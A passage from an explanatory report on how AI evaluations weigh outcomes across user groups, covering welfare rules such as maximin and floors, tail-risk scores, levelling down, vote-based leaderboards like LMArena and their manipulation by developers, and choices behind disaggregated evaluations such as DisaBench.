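Someone who answers 900,000 has an $\epsilon$ of about 0.22 and, to be consistent, should choose system A. Someone with an $\epsilon$ of 1 would accept about 476,000, which means being willing to lose more than half of the sessions, even though 1 looks like a moderate default. The method shows people what their number implies, though their answers could well differ if the question were about missed diagnoses.

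The rule also needs positive numbers, but usefulness is a difference from a baseline and can be negative. With $\epsilon = 1$, a single group at zero brings the whole score to zero, and the formula doesn't work for a group below zero. An evaluator can apply the rule to the results themselves, as here, but then has to check separately whether any group would have been better off without the system.

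### Floors and tails

A simpler compromise is to require a minimum for every group and then choose the highest mean among the systems that meet it:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_g w_g u_g \quad \text{subject to } u_g \geq f \text{ for every group } g$$

With a floor $f$ of 50, A fails and B comes first. B wins with any floor above 20 and up to 60, C wins above 60 and up to 70, and none passes a floor above 70. Floors reflect sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is whether everyone has enough, and that inequality above that level is acceptable.

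A floor is easy to explain and to write into a contract, but a small change in where it is set can reverse the result. B passes if the floor is 60 and fails if it is 61. A floor also gives a developer no credit for improvements that stay below it, such as raising a group from 20 to 49. Finally, someone has to decide what counts as enough. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023), which proposes floors under the name "minimum rate constraints", treats this as an advantage because it forces people to discuss how much harm is acceptable in a particular setting.

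Tail measures average the worst results instead of using only the very worst one. The most common, conditional value at risk, gives the average outcome in, say, the worst 5% of cases. In this example, applying it to the worst-off 5% of users gives the same result as maximin. For the worst-off 20%, A scores (15 × 60 + 5 × 20) / 20 = 50, B scores 71.3 and C scores 70. C comes first if the tail covers less than 15% of users, B if it covers between 15% and about 73%, and A if it covers more.

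These figures assume that everyone in a group gets the group's average result. In reality, some members of the large group would also do badly, and a tail measure would include them. Its main advantage over maximin for groups is that nobody has to define the groups first, as long as there are results for individual users.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, apply a tail measure to harmful answers. They gave 11 language models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models acting as judges rated every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. Each rating $h_i$ runs from 0 to 1, and apart from a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, the risk score for an answer is

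$$L = -\sum_i \log(1 - h_i)$$

This rises steeply as any rating approaches 1, and adds up when an answer is bad in several ways at once. The main measure for a model is its average $L$ on the worst 5% of prompts, which is about 45 of them:

$$\text{CVaR}_{95} = \mathbb{E}[L \mid L \geq \text{VaR}_{95}]$$

where $\text{VaR}_{95}$ is the level that marks off the worst 5%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest tail risk, 1.69, and Llama 3.1 405B the highest, 8.40. Ranking the models by tail risk gives almost the same order as ranking them by average risk, so Abhishek and colleagues' own results only partly support their argument that averages hide tail risk. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. Gemini had the higher average risk (0.46 versus 0.45) but the lower tail risk (3.50 versus 3.78).

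The measure may be more useful as a cut-off than as a ranking, and the paper recommends using it that way. A buyer who won't accept a tail risk above 4 could choose from five of the 11 models. Where two models' confidence intervals overlap, the buyer should treat them as tied. A low score could also mean that a model refuses often. Two of the three judges were themselves among the models tested, though they didn't know which model had written each answer. A more basic limit for questions about users is that SHARP's tail consists of prompts, so it can't show whether the worst answers all go to the same people.

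### Comparing one person's gain with another's

All of these rules compare results between people. Many economists have doubted that such comparisons make sense, and Lionel Robbins argued influentially against them in 1932. People have direct access only to their own minds, so a claim that one person gained more than another seems impossible to check. If the sceptics are right, dominance is the only comparison left, and nobody can rank A, B and C.

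Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that different rules require different comparisons. Using the mean requires comparing gains and losses, such as whether a 40-point gain for someone in the small group is worth more than an 8-point loss for someone in the large group. Maximin requires comparing levels to identify who is worst off.

Suppose the small group's test was harder, so that 60 on it is as good as 75 on the other tests. Correcting for this adds 15 points to the small group's result with every system. Each mean rises by 0.75, so A still comes first. But B's worst result is now 75 and C's is still 70, so maximin switches from C to B. The mean is sensitive to a different mistake, which is to assume that a point is worth the same to everyone. If it is worth more to the small group than to other users, perhaps because the group's members ask medical questions,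 the effect is the same as giving the group a larger weight. B overtakes A when a point is worth slightly more than twice as much to the small group.

Harsanyi replied to the sceptics that people make these comparisons all the time, for example when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. He thought people's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience, which act through psychological laws that apply to everyone. A judgement about someone else's benefit is therefore an estimate, which can be wrong without being meaningless. Ng also defends such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, and adopts the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as a unit.

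There is also the practical reply that a company releasing one system to everybody has to put some users' gains ahead of others' losses, whether or not it calculates anything. The objection is still a good reason to measure concrete outcomes, such as missed diagnoses or hours of work, rather than satisfaction ratings, because groups may use a rating scale differently. Harsanyi expected the worst errors when people judge how much something benefits people from a very different culture, and evaluating a chatbot with users around the world normally involves such judgments.

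### Noise in the smallest group

Maximin has a statistical weakness as well as a moral one. If an evaluator divides 1,000 test tasks among groups in proportion to their number of users, only 50 come from the small group. A result of 60% on 50 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. If B and C were each tested on a different set of 50 tasks from that group, B would score higher than C about one time in eight, even though C is really 10 points better.

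Adding groups makes this worse, because the minimum tends to come from whichever group had the worst luck. If a system's true success rate is 70% for each of 20 groups, and each group is tested on 50 tasks, the lowest of the 20 results would be about 58% on average, and a developer could spend months trying to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

This kind of noise has little effect on the mean. An error of 7 points in the small group's result changes B's mean by 0.35. Real harm to the small group would also barely change it, because the group has so little weight in the mean. Dropping groups with too little data would stabilise maximin, but it would exclude some of the people the rule is meant to protect. It is better to collect more data where it is scarce. With 500 tasks from the small group, the margin of error shrinks from about 14 points to about 4.

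### Equal, and worse for everyone

Some evaluations report only the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. The gap is 70 points for A, 22 for B and 0 for C. It would also be 0 for a system D that gave everyone 50. A rule based only on gaps would therefore rank D equal to C and above B, although every group does better with B than with D.

If equality is all that matters, making some people worse off counts as progress even when nobody benefits. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Mittelstadt and colleagues show how levelling down can happen with a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers could first reclassify some of the Black patients about whom the system is least certain from low risk to high risk. This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point the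 false alarms become unacceptable, and a gap in detection rates remains. The developers could then close it by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk. The rates would match, but more white patients would go undiagnosed and no Black patient would be better off.

Common methods for making a classifier fair do something similar without anyone intending it. They look for the most accurate classifier with equal rates across groups, but equal rates can be high or low. Equalising them with the least loss of accuracy means changing uncertain predictions in both groups, which raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and the better-served group ended up worse off in both. The usual reports wouldn't show this, because they give only the gap between groups, not each group's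 rate.

HALF has the same problem in its legal test, where models predict which human rights a court found a state had violated. Llama 3.1 8B gets a fairness score of 0.78 and GPT-4.1 gets 0.33, but Llama is fairer only in that it is about equally inaccurate for every group. When the cases are split by where the accused state is, Llama's average accuracy (measured by F1, which penalises both missed violations and false ones) is 24.8, while GPT-4.1 scores 53.8 even for its worst group.

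A strict egalitarian can accept the objection and say that D is better than B in one respect, because it is more equal. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can say this and still prefer B overall. Levelling down can also serve a further purpose. When a US county faced a lawsuit over its decision to let same-sex couples marry, it suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled the question, which put pressure on the state to treat everyone equally. And if a good is scarce, like places at a university, one group may have to lose some for another to gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues think these reasons seldom apply to AI systems. For example, detecting one patient's cancer doesn't usually prevent a doctor from detecting someone else's.

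Gaps are still a good warning that something may be wrong, as long as nobody treats closing them as the whole goal. The mean, the worst-group result and the Atkinson-adjusted mean all rank C above D. The Atkinson index alone is 0 for both, so an evaluator who reports it should also report the mean.

Floors avoid levelling down because lowering the better-served group's results does not help the other group reach the minimum. When Mittelstadt and colleagues applied a floor to a standard dataset on income, the rate of favourable predictions for women rose to match the men's rate, which did not change, but overall accuracy fell. In cancer screening, that would mean more false alarms in the group whose cancers the system used to miss, and a hospital would have to pay for the extra scans.

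## Can a leaderboard built from votes represent users who disagree?

Averages, floors and maximin all start from measured results. A leaderboard built from votes has less information to use, because each vote records only which of two answers somebody preferred, if either. The best-known one is LMArena, which began as a UC Berkeley research project in 2023 and has called itself Arena since January 2026. Visitors type their own prompts and vote for one of two answers, a tie or "both bad". By mid-2026 Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

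### From votes to one score

LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model $m$ a single strength $\theta_m$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between the two strengths. It has no term for the voter, so it gives a lawyer and a student the same chance of preferring A. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. LMArena shows some pairs of AI models more often than others, and its original method corrects for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026, *Pluralistic Leaderboards*).

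Suppose A gets 60% of the votes against B, and B gets 60% against C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 each time, so the rating model predicts odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 for A against C, or 69% of the votes. This makes it possible to compare AI systems that voters have rarely seen side by side, but it also means that the rating model can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

LMArena puts models' strengths on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 1507 (±5) and Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 1505 (±4) in early September 2026. All of the top ten scored at least 1492. A lead of 15 points corresponds to winning about 52% of the votes, so the first and tenth models were almost evenly matched.

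A model could win 52% of the votes against a rival because everyone is nearly indifferent between the two, or because 52% of users always prefer it and 48% always prefer the rival. The score is the same in both cases, but in the second, nearly half of the users would be better off choosing the lower-ranked model.

Arena's *FAQ* gives practical reasons for using Bradley-Terry. It has a long record with paired comparisons, is quick to compute and can take account of other features, which the site uses to adjust for an answer's style. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, point out that it also amounts to a particular voting rule, the Borda count, in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The rule can produce surprising winners:

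| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |

Suppose 60% of users rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes. But B averages 70%, with 40% against A and 100% against C, so B would come first if LMArena collected equally many votes on each pair. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a fault that a model can beat every other model and still not come first. The result looks quite reasonable here, though, because A is the last choice of 40% of users and B is nobody's last choice. A company that can offer only one model might well prefer B.

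The leaderboard also gives more weight to the topics users ask about most, though nobody chose those weights. When Jung and colleagues sorted LMArena's prompts by topic, about 30% were about software and AI, which probably reflects who visits the site. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings such as "hi there". Users picked a winner in 79% of those cases, even though the answers often differed little.

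### How much do groups of voters disagree?

LMArena's votes come from whoever visits, but Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited their voters. Their leaderboard, HUMAINE, covers 28 models and 23,404 people in the US and UK, in 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant chose a topic and exchanged at least three messages with two unnamed models at once, sending both the same messages. They then said which model was better overall and on four narrower criteria, such as communication style. The researchers fitted a hierarchical version of Bradley-Terry, which adjusts each model's strength for the voter's groups, and weighted the results to match the census.

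To measure disagreement, they averaged the differences between each model's rank in a group and its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Country accounts for part of that gap. In the US, the model fell from first in the youngest group to fifth in the oldest, and in the UK from second to tenth.

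Small differences in preference can cause shifts of this size, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Some of the movement must also be due to chance. But the 22 groups had similar numbers of comparisons (1,848 to 2,636 each), so chance should have moved ranks by roughly similar amounts on all three dimensions. The larger shift across age groups therefore probably reflects a real difference.

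Gemini 2.5 Pro still led overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, and it came first on all four narrower questions. The 95.6% is the researchers' confidence that Gemini has the highest census-weighted score, not the share of people who like it best. Young Americans as a group preferred Magistral. But anyone who had to pick one of these 2025 models for the general public in both countries would have had good reason to pick Gemini.

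All three authors work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants, and therefore have a commercial interest in showing that evaluators need representative samples. They have published the data, so others can check the results.

A more basic limit is that votes measure what people prefer, not what benefits them. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9% of conversations, but the study did not follow up with participants to find out whether the advice helped. GPT-4.1 rated 92.6% of conversations as having achieved their purpose, but this is one model's rating based on transcripts. When participants compared the models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the results were ties. Petrova and colleagues suggest that either the models were similar or an ordinary chat gives people too little information to judge these qualities.

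Language also seems to divide voters. Khalaf and colleagues grouped LMArena's votes by the language of the prompt and looked for pairs of models whose order changed between groups. For the five pairs with the most disagreement, two different language groups drawn at random, with larger groups more likely to be drawn, preferred opposite models 42% to 47% of the time. These are the extreme cases among many pairs. Most of the reversals were between English and other languages such as Chinese, Polish and Russian.

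### A split that the totals hide

Even a perfect count of how often each model beats each of the others can fail to show that users are divided. Haghtalab and colleagues show this with six models, a to f, and two imaginary populations. In the first, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, ten equal groups each rank the models differently. Half of the users like a best, 30% prefer b and 20% prefer c, while everyone ranks f fourth.

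In both populations, for every pair of models, exactly 60% of users prefer the model with the earlier letter. Bradley-Terry therefore gives the same ranking for both, with a first and f last. If users try the top three models and keep the one they like best, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of users in the first find only the three models they like least.

To tell the populations apart, an evaluator needs information that the vote totals for each pair leave out, such as how the same person voted on several pairs or which group each voter belongs to. Collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would replacing Bradley-Terry with another rule that uses only those totals.

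### Reserving places for large minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues use several votes from each person. They want a ranking to satisfy local stability, a condition from the theory of electing committees. A set $W_k$ of $k$ models is locally stable if, for every model $a$ outside it,

$$\Pr_i[\, a \text{ is better for user } i \text{ than every model in } W_k \,] \leq \frac{1}{k}$$

A ranking is locally stable if this holds for its top one, its top two, its top three and so on. In the divided population, the limit for a top three is one third. The Bradley-Terry ranking fails because 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c. To pass, a ranking must include f in its top three. The ranking a, b, f, c, d, e passes.

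Readers would be badly misled if they took third place in such a ranking to mean "third best", because f, the model in that place, is the worst of the six for 60% of users. The condition also protects only fairly large groups whose members agree on what they want. In a top ten, such a group is sure of finding a model it likes at least as much as any model left out only if it makes up more than 10% of users.

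The researchers' algorithm builds the ranking by sampling users, selecting models that suit many of them, and repeating the process for the users who are still poorly represented. It has to choose each person's comparisons based on their earlier answers. The number of comparisons per person grows roughly in proportion to $k$, and steeply with the precision required, so a casual visitor is unlikely to complete enough of them.

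Haghtalab and colleagues prove a much weaker guarantee than the condition itself. Their limit is about $16/k$ instead of $1/k$ for a single set of models, and about $64/k$ for a full ranking. A share of users can't exceed 100%, so the ranking limit places no constraint on a top ten, or even a top 60.

The algorithm did much better in simulations. The researchers took the top 20 models on LMArena and the site's 20 largest prompt categories, and treated each category as a cluster of users whose rankings vary randomly around that category's Bradley-Terry ranking. The overall Bradley-Terry ranking broke the stability condition for the top four and top five when users within a cluster were very similar, for the top five when they were moderately similar, and never when they were very different. The algorithm's rankings were stable every time. This is fairly mild evidence against Bradley-Terry,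 since its ranking met the condition at most cut-offs. The users were simulated from prompt categories, so the test can't show whether real people form such clusters.

### Choosing a set of winners

Khalaf and colleagues give up on ranking. Their starting point is the margin matrix, which records for each pair of models

$$M_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij} - w_{ji}}{w_{ij} + w_{ji}}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of votes for $i$ over $j$. A margin of 0.6 means that $i$ wins 80% to 20%. A maximal lottery then assigns a probability to each model, so that a model drawn at random gets at least half of the votes on average against any rival. If one model beats all the others, it receives the whole probability.

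Their example has three models and two groups of voters:

| Comparison | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against Model 2 | 80% prefer 1 | 80% prefer 1 |
| Model 2 against Model 3 | 80% prefer 2 | 80% prefer 2 |
| Model 1 against Model 3 | 80% prefer 1 | 80% prefer 3 |

Among English speakers, Model 1 beats both others and gets all the probability. Among Spanish speakers there is a cycle, and each model gets a third. (A cycle this strong would require some voters to be inconsistent, but weaker ones can occur even when everybody has a consistent ranking.)

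The problem arises when the groups are combined. If English speakers make up 51% of the voters, Model 1 narrowly beats Model 3 overall and gets all of the probability. If they make up 49%, Model 3 narrowly wins that comparison, and Model 1 gets 49.5% of the probability, Model 3 gets 49.5% and Model 2 gets 1%. A two-point change in who voted moves about half of the probability from Model 1 to Model 3, the model that most English speakers like least.

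A robust lottery avoids this by maximising the win rate in the group where it is lowest, which is maximin applied to votes. In this example it would give Model 1 a probability of two thirds and Model 2 one third. The lottery would then get at least 40% of the votes in both groups against any rival, whereas Model 1 alone would get only 20% among Spanish speakers against Model 3. An evaluator can also limit how far the groups' weights may move from their shares in the data, which gives a result between the ordinary lottery and full maximin.

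On LMArena data divided into four language groups, the ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery split its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes set aside for testing, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served group and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The same happened on HUMAINE's data, with voters grouped by ethnicity.

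A robust lottery needs a group label for every voter and protects only the labelled groups. LMArena's public data identify voters only by the language of their prompts, so the lottery can't protect older people there. A company could use the lottery by sending each request to a model drawn at random from it, but most readers would probably treat its four models as a shortlist, with no indication of which one would suit them.

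### A leaderboard for each prompt or each user

A reader who knows what they want to use a model for may not need one ranking for everybody. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, let the strengths in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the prompt $z$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A(z) - \theta_B(z))}}$$

Prompt-to-Leaderboard used up to 1.5 million LMArena votes to train a language model that reads a prompt and estimates how strong each of 130 AI models is on it. Counting votes separately for each topic would have been slow. A stable ranking for SQL, the language for querying databases, needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, but only 0.6% of prompts asked for SQL, so LMArena would have had to collect roughly a million votes in total. Its text leaderboard now has over 5 million votes, which would include about 30,000 for SQL at the same rate. But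 narrower topics still have few votes, and a new model starts with none.

Knowing the prompt helped a great deal in predicting votes. On 41,507 votes the researchers had kept out of training, the average leaderboard predicted somewhat better than a coin toss, and the best prompt-specific version improved on it by several times as much as it had improved on the coin toss. The researchers also built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the best predicted result. In January 2025 it took first place on LMArena, 25 points ahead of the previous leader. That lead equals winning about 54% of votes against the previous leader, a fairly modest gain for someone using the router.

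The method can also combine the rankings for all the prompts in one person's chat history into a personal leaderboard. These leaderboards differ only because people ask different things. A 25-year-old and a 70-year-old who type the same question get the same ranking, so the leaderboards would not reflect the age differences in HUMAINE except where age affects what people ask.

Jung and colleagues let readers decide how much each topic counts. Their interface divides LMArena's prompts into 53 topics within eight broad areas, with 400 finer categories below them. Readers choose and weight topics, and see the ranking change. In a hypothetical example, a team building a tutoring app leaves out programming and gives extra weight to explanations suited to teenagers. Readers can also inspect the prompts in each topic and see how each model did on every topic instead of just a total. Ten practitioners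 tried the interface, and their reactions suggest that it helped them look beyond the overall ranking. The study is too small to show whether they chose better models. The votes within each topic still come from LMArena's visitors, whose idea of a good explanation may not match a teenager's.

### How easily can someone manipulate the result?

Leaderboards affect sales and investment, so developers have a motive to influence them. Fleisig and colleagues simulated several kinds of manipulation on a public LMArena dataset with about 100,000 votes and 55 models. False votes, a skewed choice of prompts and extra copies of other models could each raise a model by up to 15 or 20 places. The largest rise from combining two methods was 45 places, though most models moved much less. Votes on other models can also change a model's rank, because the Borda count compares each model with all the others.

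These figures probably overstate the danger to LMArena's main leaderboard. The researchers didn't try to manipulate the live site, and the amount of manipulation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for coding or search, are closer in size to the one in the experiment.

Rankings can also shift without cheating. Including or leaving out one developer's family of models moved other models by up to four places relative to one another, although some of this was chance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few developers could privately test many versions of a model on LMArena and publish only the best score. It identified 27 such versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would still overstate their quality by about two standard errors, by luck alone. LMArena has disputed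 how serious these problems are. It also has a commercial interest, since it sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

No reasonable voting rule is immune to manipulation. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from voting theory, implies that with three or more candidates, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any rule in a broad class, unless a single voter decides the outcome. Some rules are harder to manipulate than others, but which ones depends on the method of attack. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who train a model on a benchmark's own tasks. On a benchmark with 24 tasks, a typical model would have to train on 22 of them to reach first place if the ranking used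 average win rates, which work like the Borda count, but on only 13 if it used average scores. The Borda count therefore resists this kind of cheating well, despite its weaknesses when people vote.

The proposed repairs have different weaknesses. Adding weaker near-copies of a model doesn't change the other models' probabilities in a robust lottery. But full maximin ignores group size, so a few hundred false votes in a language with little data could matter as much as many thousands in English. Local stability requires the site to link each person's votes, probably through accounts, which would make mass voting harder but visitors somewhat less anonymous. If a leaderboard uses fixed topic weights, flooding it with prompts on one topic doesn't increase that topic's weight. Fleisig and colleagues recommend giving clusters of prompts equal weight for this reason.

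### Which repair suits which decision?

| Method | Data needed | What the reader gets | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Votes | One ranking | None for any group |
| Local stability | Many votes from each person | One ranking, with places for large minorities | Strong in simulations, weak in theory |
| Maximal lottery | Votes | Probabilities for one or more models | At least half of the pooled votes against any rival |
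| Robust lottery | Votes and group labels | Probabilities for one or more models | Best achievable win rate in the worst-served labelled group |
| Prompt-to-Leaderboard | Votes and prompts | A ranking for each prompt or history | None, because it is a prediction |
| User-weighted topics | Votes, topics and the reader's weights | A ranking for that mix of topics | None for any group |

Someone choosing a model for their own work would probably learn most from a prompt-specific or user-weighted leaderboard, and the user-weighted one is easier to check. A company that offers its customers several models has more use for a stable top five or the set of models in a robust lottery, because each customer can choose among those models.

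When users disagree, a company that has to give everyone the same model must favour some of them over others. In the population divided 60 to 40, a robust lottery would choose between a and f with equal probability. Users in either group would then be equally likely to get their favourite model or the one they like least. If the company offered both models and let people choose, everyone could have their favourite.

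## By which groups and contexts should results be broken down?

A floor, a worst-group score or a robust lottery can protect only groups that somebody has labelled. Choosing the groups is one of several decisions behind a disaggregated evaluation, and each can change the results.

### The choices behind a breakdown

Barocas and colleagues list these choices, mostly using face-recognition software as their example. The first is the goal. An exploratory evaluation looks for gaps worth investigating, whereas a confirmatory one tests a hypothesis stated in advance. Confirmatory evaluations are much harder because they have to rule out other explanations for a gap. When NIST, the US standards agency, tested face-recognition systems, the systems failed to match photographs of Asian people more often than photographs of Black or white people. But NIST noted that the time between the two photographs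 in each pair also differed between groups, which might explain the result. Barocas and colleagues think that most well-known evaluations are best read as exploratory.

Developers evaluating their own system can test each component, and can do so before release. Outside evaluators have more credibility, but they usually see only the system's inputs and outputs. Careful test design can partly make up for this limited access. Researchers who tested five companies' speech-recognition systems had Black and white speakers say the same words. The systems made more errors with the Black speakers, and because the words were identical, the researchers could be fairly sure that the problem was in how the systems processed sound.

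Evaluators can group people by social categories, such as race and gender, or by visible traits, such as skin tone and whether they wear glasses. Social categories shape people's lives, but people disagree about their boundaries, and an evaluator often can't tell which category someone belongs to. Visible traits are easier to record, but a finding about people with short hair doesn't establish anything about gender.

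Test data can come from an existing dataset, the web, logs of the system in use, or people recruited for the purpose. Existing datasets cost least but may contain few members of the groups that matter. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two datasets that Buolamwini and Gebru considered for *Gender Shades*, so they built their own from the websites of six parliaments. Logs match real use but seldom record who the users were.

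The metric determines whose harm the evaluation counts. If a face-verification system controls an office door, letting in a stranger harms the employer, while shutting out an employee harms the employee. Evaluators can also make the same result look large or small. If the system wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, they can report a gap of nine percentage points or a tenfold difference in wrongful rejection rates. The difference would sound even milder if they reported correct acceptance rates of 99% and 90%.

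### How one choice changed a finding

Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, tested how well CLIP, an image model, recognised objects in photographs of men and of women. One of their metrics was average precision, which builds on precision. For ties, precision is the share of images tagged "tie" that really contain one:

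$$\text{precision} = \frac{\alpha \, \text{TPR}}{\alpha \, \text{TPR} + (1-\alpha) \, \text{FPR}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of images that contain a tie, TPR is the share of those that the model tags correctly, and FPR is the share of the other images that it tags by mistake.

Suppose a model tags 80% of the photographs that contain a tie and wrongly tags 10% of those that don't, for both men and women. If half of the photographs of men contain a tie, the model's precision for men is 89%. If a tenth of the photographs of women do, its precision for women is 47%. Precision differs by 42 points even though the model's error rates are the same for both groups.

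Hall and colleagues first used the method of earlier studies and found no significant overall gap between CLIP's results on images of men and women. They then gave both groups one image containing the object for every five without it, and corrected the group labels, which had included some pictures of animals that annotators had labelled "mother" and "child". After these changes, CLIP did better on images of men, and the group with the better results switched for earrings and helmets.

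The equal mix is the better test of whether the model makes more errors with one group. However, someone searching a photo library for ties cares how many of the results are right, and that depends on how common ties are. Even with the equal mix, some gaps between groups remained that the model may not have caused. In one dataset, for example, "base" often meant a baseball base in pictures of men and the bottom of an object in pictures of women.

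CLIP is an old model, but the problem persists. *Position* (2026) reports that the same generative model can be judged fair under one evaluation protocol and unfair under another. Both results can be correct, so it is hard to tell whether a developer's fix has improved the model or only changed the test.

### Five grounds for choosing groups

| Ground | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | Race, sex, religion | Disadvantages that the law doesn't list, such as poor reading |
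| Need or vulnerability | Blind users | Differences among people with the same condition |
| Skill and experience | First-time users | Skill that varies by task, so that an expert programmer may be a novice at tax |
| Language | Prompts in Polish | Dialects, and people who switch to English because their own language works badly |
| Task or stakes | Drug doses | Differences among people with the same task |

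Legally protected attributes are a natural place to start, since a gap between these groups may be unlawful and can add to an existing injustice. But equal performance does not guarantee a lawful outcome. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) shows that a model can pass a test of equal performance across groups and still lead an employer to select fewer Black and Hispanic candidates than white ones. Race or sex may also be only loosely connected to the cause of a failure. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that some researchers prefer variables closer to the cause.

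Skill is often closer than demographic traits to the cause of differences in results. For example, in the Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser, a breakdown by sex or ethnicity might not have revealed the harm to owners who were already struggling. But evaluators have to measure skill before people use the system.

Evaluators can usually identify the language and the task from the prompt alone. *FailureScope* (2026) sorts 1,253 difficult tasks by which of 18 models fail them, producing 25 coherent clusters that cut across benchmarks. The pattern of failures was a better guide to these clusters than the content of the tasks. Buyers can use a breakdown like this to see which kinds of work not to give a model. An evaluator with little money could start with language and task, then recruit people from the groups that a failure would harm most.

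### Which groups do companies choose?

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) studied 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed a manager from each team, then held workshops where members of seven of the teams planned a disaggregated evaluation. Every team identified more groups than it could test. To choose among them, participants considered how severe the harm seemed, how easily they could get data or fix a gap, how much bad publicity might result, and which customers or markets mattered most.

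Each of these criteria has a bias. One participant's example of a problem the team could fix quickly was British English, whose speakers are unlikely to be among the worst served. Worrying about publicity favours people who can make a complaint go viral. Another participant suggested multiplying the harm by the group's share of users. This is much the same as a severity-weighted mean, and it puts small groups last unless the harm to them is very great.

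Almost every team worked at a company that ranked markets or languages in tiers and released products to the top tier first. A product manager worried that people in a lower tier might get a productivity tool two years late and fall further behind in the meantime. On a team that built fraud detection, the paying customer chose the metric, and the people whose payments the system might wrongly block had no part in the discussion.

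The participants were volunteers, so the study can't show how common these practices are, and it predates today's chatbots. Newer interviews with 26 practitioners across 23 countries suggest that the difficulty remains. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) concludes from them that teams still need to agree with the people concerned on definitions and metrics that suit the context.

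### Letting the people affected define the harm

For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) involved disabled people before choosing what to measure. More than 100 took part in five workshops, where they described how AI systems had failed them. Disabled contributors then agreed on 12 categories of harm with specialists in provoking model failures, and could veto any category they didn't find meaningful.

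An outsider would find some of the harms hard to anticipate. A blind person who asks how to cook an egg might be told to touch the hot pan. Someone who is afraid to leave the house might ask what could go wrong outside and get a thorough list that makes the fear worse. Both answers respond to the question without using offensive words.

The researchers wrote 175 prompts and gave them to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Four annotators, who between them had experience of several kinds of disability, judged the 525 answers without knowing which model had written them. Two annotators judged each answer, and a fifth person decided the 27% of cases where they disagreed. Overall, 23.6% of answers counted as harmful. The rate was 37.3% for prompts about vision, 30.0% for hearing and speech, and 17.5% for neurodiversity and learning. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 1% of the answers that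 annotators labelled harmful, and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%.

An average for "disabled users" would have hidden the difference between 37.3% and 17.5%. The prompts differed by disability, which could explain part of the gap. But this is less likely because the gap appeared in all three models and in nine of the ten categories the researchers could compare. The rates don't estimate how often disabled people get harmful answers in daily life, because the researchers designed the prompts to expose harm and 94 of them were adversarial. About one in seven of the ordinary questions led to a harmful answer.

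Kim and colleagues work at Microsoft, which also makes Phi-4, the model with the lowest rate. Hiding the models' names from annotators reduces the concern about bias. The workshop participants came from a network for disabled employees, and people whose disabilities keep them out of work might have named other harms.

### Finding weak spots that nobody predicted

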